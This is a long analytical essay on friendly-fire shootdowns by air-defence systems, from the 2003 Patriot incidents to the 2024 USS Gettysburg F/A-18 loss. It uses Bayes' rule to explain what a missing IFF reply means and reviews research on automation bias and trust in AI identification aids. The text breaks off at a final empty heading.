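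The U.S. Army added satellite radio at battalion command posts and changed the software to improve classification and track matching. The radio gives a battalion better contact with the higher headquarters that identify aircraft and authorise fire. Satellite radio alone would not have reconnected the battery that shot down the Tornado, because that battery's poor connection was with its own battalion.

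The Defense Science Board had also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control. The Army moved toward more operator control by adding oversight to engagement decisions and teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. It also tested a larger control centre at battalion level, similar to the one on an Aegis cruiser, after concluding that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone.

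### What later tests found

In 2006 the Army tested Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), new software designed partly to correct the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley and his colleagues observed the test and found that friendly fire was still far too common, as were conditions likely to cause it, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks. The test crews had been poorly prepared, so the results do not show how well the software might have performed with better-prepared crews.

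Poor preparation was a wider problem, though. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2007, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. It also found that Patriot exchanged information with other air-defence systems much better than in 2002. But the Army had only one suitable simulator and could test only one battery at a time, so it could not realistically test how several batteries might confirm one another's mistakes.

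The next build, PDB-6.5, met most of its objectives in tests in late 2008. But DOT&E's fiscal year 2009 report of the same title describes ground tests in which Patriot misclassified targets, engaged some it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have attacked. The Army could not test Mode 5 on that occasion because the civil aviation authorities were worried about transmissions from its interrogators.

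In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not been trained for. He welcomed the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong, but noted that training courses were not substantially longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

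DOT&E's *Patriot*, which covers fiscal year 2016, broadly supports him on training. Across user tests of three successive software builds, DOT&E judged that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements. The Army intended a newer build, PDB-8, to improve identification and reduce false tracks. In ground tests with mostly simulated targets, PDB-8 did not always classify them properly, and anomalies suggested that its IFF was worse than the previous build's. The Army changed the software and planned to check the corrections in operational testing that ran until August 2017. It also postponed until 2021 a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, which the crew had mistaken the Tornado for, because no suitable target was available. DOT&E had called for such a test in its 2007 report.

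Less public detail is available on more recent work. DOT&E has listed a report on a user test of the following build, PDB-8.1, without giving its findings. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* covers a new radar that the Army is developing. Army testers completed an operational assessment of prototypes in December 2024, and DOT&E issued a classified report on it in April 2025. The Army planned more tests for fiscal year 2026, and DOT&E intended to issue another classified report after them.

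## How likely is it that an aircraft that does not reply is hostile?

The probability that a silent aircraft is hostile depends mainly on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply and how many of them there are for each enemy. In the 2003 Iraq war, friendly aircraft outnumbered Iraqi missiles so heavily that a radar track that did not reply was probably friendly, even if nearly every friendly transponder worked.

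### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the chance that a silent track is hostile. In words, it is the number of silent hostile tracks divided by the number of all silent tracks, friendly and hostile. As a formula:

P(hostile | silent) = P(silent | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ [P(silent | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(silent | friend) × P(friend)]

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given", so P(silent | friend) is the chance that a friend fails to reply. P(hostile) is the prior probability, meaning the share of tracks that are hostile, as estimated before anyone sends a query.

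The chance that a silent aircraft is a friend depends partly on how many friends and enemies are flying. People easily confuse it with the chance that a friend is silent, which does not. If 99 percent of friends reply and no enemy does, a silent aircraft is about 99 percent likely to be hostile only where friends and enemies are equally numerous.

### An illustration with the 2003 figures

The example below uses the Defense Science Board's counts of 41,000 friendly flights and 9 hostile missiles, and assumes that a battery observes each flight and missile once. The error rates are invented, so the results are not an estimate of how Patriot performed.

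If 1 percent of friends fail to reply and no missile replies, about 410 friends and 9 missiles will be silent, so about 2 percent of silent tracks will be hostile. Silence is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance that a track is a missile about a hundredfold, from only about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose that the software also looks for a missile-like flight path, and that this second cue flags every missile and wrongly flags 1 friend in 1,000. If silent friends are no more likely than other friends to be wrongly flagged, the software flags an average of about 0.4 of the 410 silent friends, along with the 9 missiles. But if the cue wrongly flags 1 in 20 silent friends, the software flags about 20 of them, and most of the flagged tracks are friendly.

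| Tracks | Friends | Missiles | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41,000 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Silent | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| Silent and flagged, independent errors | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |
| Silent and flagged, linked errors | 20 | 9 | 30% |

Testing the flight-path cue by itself might not reveal which of the last two rows applies. In both cases, the cue could wrongly flag 41 of the 41,000 friends, or 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, nearly all of those 41 aircraft also send a correct reply, which protects them, but if the errors are linked, about half of them send no reply.

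The share of friends that are silent may be higher than the assumed 1 percent. The Defense Science Board's public summary criticises Mode 4 but gives no failure rate. If the share were 10 percent, 4,100 friends would be silent, and only about 1 silent track in 450 would be a missile. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, uses invented figures in which 40 percent of friends and 90 percent of enemies do not reply. With those figures, silence slightly more than doubles the odds that a track is hostile.

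### Why errors occur together

Two errors are independent if one doesn't make the other more likely. Missed replies to repeated queries are often not independent. If every missed reply were a separate accident, only about 4 of the 41,000 friends would miss two queries in a row, and a track that was silent both times would more likely than not be a missile. But a broken transponder misses every query. If all the failures were of that kind, the same 410 friends would stay silent however often the crew asked.

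A single fault can also affect cues that seem unrelated. Battle damage may disable a jet's transponder and also make it fly home by an unusual route. The fault can also be on the defenders' side. The battery that shot down the Tornado was missing communications equipment, so it lacked the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence summary suggests it may have lacked the Mode 1 codes for the same reason.

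When the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, several of the defenders' sources of information were degraded. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent IFF failures and repeated losses of the Link 16 data network. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. A Navy officer said the IFF software problem existed "across the board", so a query from a second ship might have failed for the same reason.

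According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the crew had wrongly believed IFF and Link 16 were working. In terms of Bayes' rule, the crew assumed a low probability of getting no reply from a friendly aircraft, when that night the probability was quite high.

A system can also link its classification of a track to the missing reply by treating silence as evidence of a missile, as Patriot's criteria did in 2003. Suppose a missile symbol appears only on silent tracks with a missile-like path, and 30 percent of the tracks with that symbol are missiles. An operator who then counts the missing reply again at full weight will judge such a track about 98 percent likely to be hostile. The true figure is still 30 percent, because every track with that symbol is silent.

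NATO's standard method for combining identification evidence also relies on independence between sources. It converts each source's output into a set of probabilities, then multiplies these across sources. Stroscher and Schneider, who supported the development of the standard, explain in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000) that conditional independence allows this multiplication. Conditional independence means that, for an object of a given kind, an error by one source does not make an error by another more likely.

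*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes checks that alert the operator when sources contradict each other. These checks would miss many linked errors, because such errors tend to make the sources agree. Bodenmüller's recommendation that units exchange their underlying evidence, instead of only their final identifications, may help more. A unit that receives only the label "hostile" cannot assess the basis for it, but with the evidence it might notice that two reports came from the same observation.

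NATO was aware of the problem. The contents list of its standard *STANAG 4162* (2009), an edition since replaced, includes a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies".

Linked errors may matter less for some combinations of sources. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013), which describes tests of a prototype called Horizon, reports that independence was "not a serious concern for most sources", except for intelligence reports, whose origins are often unclear. But the tests used a small set of synthetic data, which would contain a shared equipment fault only if someone had included one.

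### How the ratio of friends to enemies changes the answer

The next table keeps the same invented error rates and varies only the number of friends per hostile track.

| Friends per hostile track | Chance hostile if silent | Chance hostile if silent and flagged, linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 (2003 figures) | 2% | 30% |
| 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

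The same equipment can therefore justify opposite conclusions in two wars. The NATO method includes the expected mix of forces as a separate input, which Bodenmüller calls the Force Mix Ratio. Stroscher and Schneider studied how imprecise inputs affected the outcome and reported satisfactory results. This is plausible for modest errors, but a crew that used a ratio of 10 to 1 in the conditions of 2003 would be wrong by a factor of more than 400.

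The ratio was very different in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 11,000 American combat flights by 28 March. Lokmat Times' *Kuwait air defences dealt with 14 hostile ballistic missiles, 12 drones* puts Kuwait's total by 29 March at 307 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 616 drones. According to the defence publisher Janes (2026), the United Arab Emirates had engaged 433 ballistic missiles, 19 cruise missiles and 1,977 drones by the end of March.

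These figures give about 15 American combat flights for each ballistic missile, or about 3 for each missile or drone of any kind. The comparison is crude because the flights took place across a whole region, many of them probably far from any Gulf air-defence battery. The flight count also leaves out allied and civil aircraft, and the missile and drone totals cover only two countries. Even so, matching the 2003 ratio would take hundreds of times as many friendly flights.

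With 3 to 15 friends per hostile object and the 1 percent failure rate from the illustration, a silent track would be hostile roughly 87 to 97 percent of the time. But a rule to fire on every silent track would still endanger every friend that failed to reply, and 1 percent of 11,000 flights is 110. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that friendly fire brought down three American F-15s in the first weeks of that war.

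An average for a whole war or region also does not show changes from hour to hour. When aircraft return from a strike, nearly everything approaching the defenders may be friendly, and a few minutes later most of the new tracks may be missiles.

### How the costs set the threshold

A crew also needs to know how likely a track must be to be hostile before firing makes sense. If the only choices are to fire now or not at all, firing does less expected harm when:

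P(hostile) > cost of firing on a friend ÷ (cost of firing on a friend + cost of not firing on an enemy)

If firing on a friend and letting an enemy through are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile. The threshold rises to 80 percent if firing on a friend is four times as bad, and falls to 20 percent if letting an enemy through is four times as bad. In the 2003 illustration, the silent and flagged track has a 30 percent chance of being hostile when the errors are linked, so it is a target only in the last case. Because the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, an aircraft carrier's defenders can use a lower one than fighters defending a wide area.

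Ralston works through a more detailed version with four sources: IFF, visual observation, non-cooperative sensors and a data network. His invented costs imply that a track should be at least 90 percent likely to be an enemy before anyone declares it hostile. When 9 out of 10 tracks are friendly, the rule with the lowest expected cost declares only about 13 percent of enemies hostile. It labels another 65 percent of them "unknown-assume enemy", which would not necessarily lead to an attack.

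When 99 out of 100 tracks are friendly, that rule never results in a hostile declaration. Even if all four sources indicate an enemy, the track is only about 73 percent likely to be one, by Ralston's figures. When he assumes that half the tracks are hostile and that mistaking an enemy for a friend is at least as serious as mistaking a friend for an enemy, many more combinations of evidence justify a hostile declaration.

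Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. Ralston adds three further imperfect sources, including whether the aircraft is following the airspace rules and where it came from. At the setting where half of all enemies are declared hostile, the share of friends wrongly declared hostile falls from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent. But he assumes that the new sources are independent of the old ones and of each other, and leaves the effect of partial correlation for later research.

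The NATO method puts these harms into tables. For each identity it could recommend, the software weights the harm of each possible error by its probability, then recommends the identity with the lowest risk. Different tables apply when the alert state changes from peace to tension, or when a track enters a zone that the unit must keep clear for its own protection. The recommended identity may therefore change even though the evidence has not, and "hostile" may be the safest assumption rather than the most likely one. Another unit that treats the label as a finding of fact will overestimate the evidence behind it.

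### When there are only seconds to decide

A crew facing a real missile may die if it waits for better evidence. FlightGlobal reports that the battery that shot down the Tornado had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Its crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide about the Tornado. The crew also had reason to think the average for the whole war did not apply, because most of the 41,000 flights never headed straight for their radar.

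This is a good argument for a low threshold, but a weaker one for thinking the track was probably a missile. The Tornado was descending toward an air base, where friendly aircraft could be expected at any hour. The nine missiles in the Defense Science Board's count were all ballistic, while the symbol on the display stood for an anti-radiation missile. The relevant prior was the chance of meeting an anti-radiation missile, and the RAF board's narrower criteria would have reflected it.

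Urgency makes waiting more dangerous, but it doesn't change the probability that the aircraft is hostile. In the illustration, firing on silence alone makes sense only if letting a missile through is more than about 45 times as bad as shooting down a friend. For a track that is both silent and flagged, with linked errors, it needs to be only a little more than twice as bad. A crew protecting hundreds of soldiers could reasonably judge it that much worse, but a ratio of 45 is much harder to defend.

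A crew can often wait before deciding whether to fire, though not if it has only ten seconds. If it has a minute and could still intercept the missile after 40 seconds, waiting that long adds little risk and may produce new evidence, as it probably would have with the Tornado.

Nobody can estimate prior probabilities and the consequences of a wrong decision in ten seconds, so commanders and designers have to make most of these estimates beforehand and revise them as the mix of aircraft and missiles changes. They also need a way to alert crews whose interrogator or data link has failed, because an aircraft's silence is then almost no evidence that it is hostile.

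## When do people trust an identification system too much or too little?

A crew that knows how likely a silent aircraft is to be hostile must still decide how much to trust its equipment. People tend to trust an identification system too much when it is usually right and they have had little practice with its mistakes, and too little when they have seen it fail without understanding why. How much they should trust it depends on how reliable it is in the situation at hand, which may differ from its record in tests.

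Automation bias is the habit of relying too heavily on automated systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as the Patriot crews did in 2003 when they fired at aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

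### Why a supervisor may miss a mistake

Over-trust is a false belief about the system. The operator sees a missile symbol, assumes it is correct and doesn't check the target's speed. Reliable equipment can make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

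Under-trust, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting system output that should be believed. Hawley's example is a mass ballistic missile attack, in which operators who insist on controlling every engagement could be overwhelmed. Kahn and colleagues also cite the *Vincennes*, but they go too far in saying that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner. Aegis had recorded a civil code but could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

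Even an operator who doubts the system may lose vigilance and miss a warning after hours in which nothing has happened. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's inquiry, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long periods while monitoring a machine.

An operator can also be alert and sceptical but lack situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. While the software handles the tracks, the operator may not know which friendly flights are due back or which mode the system is in. When something goes wrong, the operator may have only seconds to work this out and make a decision. Operators who rarely control engagements themselves can also lose the skill over months.

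Telling a crew to be more sceptical addresses only over-trust, and it may increase under-trust. Shorter shifts might help operators stay vigilant, but someone would still have to tell the next operator which aircraft to expect.

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Even in semi-automatic mode, an operator who cannot recognise a wrong classification will approve it along with the correct ones, so the approval step adds delay but no judgement. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users consider it met if somebody is sitting at the console.

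This is Hawley's expert judgement, based on more than 35 years of work on air defence, and he does not measure how often untrained crews approve errors. He also doubts whether any training can make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous system. Patriot officers examined the flight data and spared White's wingman, which shows that people can sometimes overrule the software, at least when the crew has time.

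### When the aid answers "unknown"

Soldiers on foot have the same difficulty with missing replies as air-defence crews. In one type of device, a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the device reports the target as unknown. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises a Canadian research project on how people use such aids.

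In one experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands asked 24 volunteers to identify and shoot enemies in a simulation, with and without an aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told only half of the volunteers how reliable it was.

They measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from the person's readiness to fire when unsure (response bias). Both can be calculated from how often the person shoots enemies and how often they shoot friends. The theory also gives an ideal response bias, which depends on the same probabilities and harms as the firing threshold described earlier.

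Suppose that shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. If 80 percent of the targets that the aid labels "unknown" are enemies, the shooter should fire unless the target's appearance favours a friend by more than 4 to 1. If only half are enemies, the shooter should fire only if the target looks more like an enemy than a friend. A volunteer who fires as readily in the second case as in the first is relying too much on the aid.

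The volunteers were poor at estimating the aid's reliability themselves. Those who knew the true figure adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately. Volunteers who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely correlated. Bryant takes this to mean that beliefs about reliability affect behaviour through trust. That is plausible, but correlations among 24 people cannot establish causation.

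In a second experiment, the researchers varied how the user activated the aid and how it gave its answer, to see whether the differences between simulated aids and real prototypes mattered. The changes affected how much volunteers said they trusted the aid, but generally not how much they relied on it. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for measuring reliance directly.

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) reports earlier experiments that show how under-trust can develop. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also increased trust in the aid even when that trust was unwarranted.

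### How people respond to AI advice

The aids in these older experiments were much simpler than the AI systems armed forces now use. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively to speed up targeting. Maven combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Earlier, a 20-person Army unit using Maven had matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff. If fewer people check more recommendations, each person's willingness to question them matters more.

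Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries reacted to AI advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

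In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI overestimate how well they understand it.

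A high rate of changed answers does not by itself show over-trust, because some participants changed their answers to follow correct advice. Many also had good reason to want help, since participants on average identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, and guessing would have produced about 50 percent.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

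| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | About 8% | About 18% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row understate the danger because they appear to count every round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The third row comes from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

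Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was equally common in both groups, but the data do not support this well. About half of the advice was correct, so the cadets kept their answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. They had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in most of those rounds their answer was probably already right. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often they rejected good advice.

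The lower rate of over-trust among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and teaching about AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had become widely known, and far more of them were men. In the statistical model, a participant's background in AI, trust in AI and practice score did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, so knowledge of AI may not be what made the cadets less likely to over-trust.

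In both studies, the researchers decided whether each piece of advice would be right, so neither needed a working AI system. The results show how people respond to short advice labelled as coming from an AI. A system that explained a wrong identification persuasively might mislead more people.

### Does it help to show how reliable the system is?

The best evidence for this remedy comes from the Canadian experiments. In one, researchers told volunteers how reliable the aid was, and a third experiment tested ways of displaying its reliability. Volunteers became better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the target's identity and the reliability of that identification appeared in one display rather than separately.

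General assurances about testing are less useful. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. The stronger description made people only about 2 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. The effect was larger among the cadets in the later study, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. But those advisers were no more accurate than the others, so the description gave the cadets no useful information about accuracy.

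Accurate information about a system can also have mixed effects. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes Justin Hollands, one of the Canadian researchers, on a later experiment with an automatic target detector. Participants who knew which way the detector was biased became more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They still detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

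A single reliability figure for an IFF system would mislead because the meaning of "no reply" changes with the mix of aircraft. A useful display would have to account for the expected traffic. It would also have to detect its own faults, which is harder. The crew of the *Gettysburg* believed that their IFF and data link were working, and a confidence figure based on the same assumption would have reinforced the mistake.

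### Does training on failures help?

Hawley reports that after the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The recommendation is sound because a crew can perform standard drills perfectly and still have no experience of the situations where its judgement matters most.

There is less evidence about results. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a trial in which expert operators taught soldiers from an operational Patriot unit through deliberate practice, which is repeated work on tasks that stretch trainees' skills, with feedback. He reports positive results but gives no error rates. Units could afterwards acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. He also says operators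 of such systems need several years of full-time work to become competent.

Experiments suggest that training can reduce one kind of over-trust but not the other. In a simulated flight task described in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, people trained about automation bias were less likely to follow wrong instructions from the system, but no less likely to miss problems it failed to report. This fits the difference between belief and attention, since a warning about false alarms does not help an operator notice something the display never showed.

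Judging by the students who looked for camouflaged soldiers, showing people a system's failures may make them reject it when it is right, while explaining the failures may make them trust it too much. Trainees therefore need practice with correct and incorrect classifications that look alike, so that they learn which information distinguishes them. Simulators can provide this practice only for failures that someone has thought to include.

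### Does it help to require a second person to agree?

A second person can help by catching mistakes that the first person misses, but that is unlikely if both are looking at the same wrong symbol. Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems that the system had not reported.

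The West Point experiment also provides a rough test of a second opinion from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human as after advice from an AI, so a mistaken colleague might mislead them about as easily as mistaken software. But the analyst could not veto a decision, so the experiment does not show how a rule requiring agreement would work.

*The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) studied 60 command-and-control teams, each made up of one person and two software agents. Research on such teams cannot show whether a second human would improve a decision.

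Commanders had already added a second check when White's F/A-18 was lost. If Hawley's account is right, nobody knowingly approved the launch, so the incident was a poor test of that check. If Central Command's account is right, the crews made the same mistake, and their agreement made it more convincing.

The Army later added Weapon Safe, a feature that prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. So making a launcher ready no longer starts an attack. But an operator who has bad information can still make a bad decision.

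A better rule would require the second person to use different evidence, such as the flight schedule or a separate radar. This check takes time, which a crew may not have when a ballistic missile is approaching.

### Can volunteers stand in for crews under fire?

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from military personnel on their aircraft task. The later West Point results weaken that assumption, because the cadets followed wrong advice much less often than civilians of similar age and education. But the cadets were not trained air-defence operators. The Patriot crews of 2003 had more relevant experience and still over-trusted their system, partly because the Army had taught them to. Military training can therefore reduce or increase over-trust, depending on what instructors teach.

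Experiments with military volunteers are often small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* used twelve soldiers. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 undergraduates (average age 19) with 29 members of a special operations group (average age 38), so any difference between the two groups could come from age as easily as from military experience.

Short tests also don't show how vigilance declines over time. Half of the cadets finished the West Point survey within about 12 minutes, and the advice was wrong so often that they had good reason to stay suspicious. A Patriot operator might watch hundreds of correctly classified tracks before a wrong one appears, so laboratory results may underestimate how often real crews miss errors. The stakes were also lower for the cadets, who earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course marks, than for a real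 crew that may believe a missile is about to kill them.

Another experiment in the Canadian project used a weak substitute for fear, which is difficult to reproduce. In it, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to shoot. When written instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile soldiers and were slightly more likely to mistake friends or neutrals for enemies, although the second effect was marginal. Real danger may have a much larger effect, which the experiment could not measure.

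Bryant planned to test the project's findings in the field. The team considered a military exercise in Florida in July 2008, but could not measure the relevant decisions there. Forward air controllers, who make many of those decisions, were helping to run the exercise instead of taking part. Organisers of other exercises were reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment, and the team abandoned the field test. Laboratory studies are still useful for comparing displays or types of advice, but their error rates are not estimates of how often trained crews would fire on friendly forces in combat.

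## Why were friendly jets shot down again in 2024 and 2026?

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two US Navy F/A-18 jets for cruise missiles and fired missiles at them as the jets returned to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile brought down a jet, and the other narrowly missed. The crew did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty, but Navy investigators concluded that the crew had enough other information to avoid the mistake.

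The causes of two later incidents are still largely unknown. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. In December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what the US military provisionally called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. No published investigation attributes either incident to an IFF failure.

### Two missiles in about a minute

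The *Gettysburg* coordinated air defence for the strike group of the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships.

On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Air Force Times reports that the change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors with concerns. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and heard reports of more drones. The crew therefore had good reason to expect another missile.

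The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes several problems that coincided as the jets returned. A new shift was taking over in the ship's control room. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so a helicopter could land. The ship's IFF and the radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead were both malfunctioning.

The new shift did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the returning jets appeared on its displays as unknown. Observers on the ship also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, so an enemy missile seemed the obvious explanation.

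The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land. Its two crew members saw a missile leave the *Gettysburg* and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until the missile turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered them from the sea.

About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile turn toward them. The pilot accelerated and briefly delayed ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed about 100 feet behind the jet. The *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

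### Nobody gave the order to stop

The two launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, so some accounts give that date. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a display where others had identified a missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

Investigators found that for almost five minutes the strike group officer supervising the battle did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. TWZ also reports confusion about what the *Gettysburg* was firing at, and says that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The carrier and the cruiser were also giving the aircrews conflicting information.

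Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports the investigators' view that the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second launch. He had only about a minute between the launches to do so. Most of the five-minute delay came after both missiles had left the ship, so a quicker order might not have saved either jet. But the delay left the third jet and any other returning aircraft at risk.

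### The ship could not see who was friendly

The jets could identify themselves electronically mainly by answering an IFF query or by reporting their position and identity over Link 16. Both methods depended on the ship's equipment to receive the information, match it to the right track and display it.

The *Gettysburg* had been having trouble for weeks with the system that lets the cruiser work with other units. According to Business Insider, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system early in the deployment, which affected identification, tracking and the coordination of weapons. Link 16 had also been down for about three hours that evening.

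The IFF faults were intermittent. Crew members described outdated replies on the display, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match to tracks from a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. A jet's transponder could therefore have sent a correct reply that no one on the cruiser saw.

The crew had not properly reported these failures to their superiors, and the strike group had done little about them. The new shift therefore assumed the equipment was working, which made an "unknown" track seem more likely to be a missile. If friendly jets and missiles are equally numerous and IFF identifies 99 percent of the jets, an unknown track is about 99 percent likely to be a missile. If IFF has stopped working altogether, every track stays unknown and the chance is only 50 percent.

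These figures are invented, and the *Gettysburg*'s IFF was working intermittently rather than failing completely. But an operator who did not know about the fault would have treated the label as much stronger evidence than it was. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made the error worse, since it left no innocent explanation for an unknown track.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three cruisers of this kind, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its findings. He writes that at least one operator did receive a friendly reply from the jet. The crew then reduced the radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator apparently recognised the jet from its radar transmissions but entered this into the computer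 without saying it aloud, and a software fault delayed the report.

Eyer's sources each knew only part of the story, so these details are uncertain, but they fit the faults the investigators listed. If he is right, the ship had both cooperative and non-cooperative evidence that the jet was friendly, and neither reached the captain. Eyer also writes that the Navy had delivered the software with known faults and did not tell the crew about them.

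### Seven days out of 45

A crew that knows when aircraft are due back can also recognise them without IFF or Link 16. The cruiser *Gettysburg* took no part in planning the strikes, and its control-room team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The carrier's air wing had prepared a briefing on air defence, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it.

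The cruiser had also spent little time with the ships and aircraft it was supposed to protect. It operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. By then, the *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* had been apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea on the deployment.

Training before the deployment had not made up for this. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group but cut it to two days because it had too few refuelling ships on the US East Coast. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that the exercise had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. An extra week at sea might have exposed the IFF and Link 16 problems, or at least taught people on the two ships what to expect from each other.

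### Was the captain to blame?

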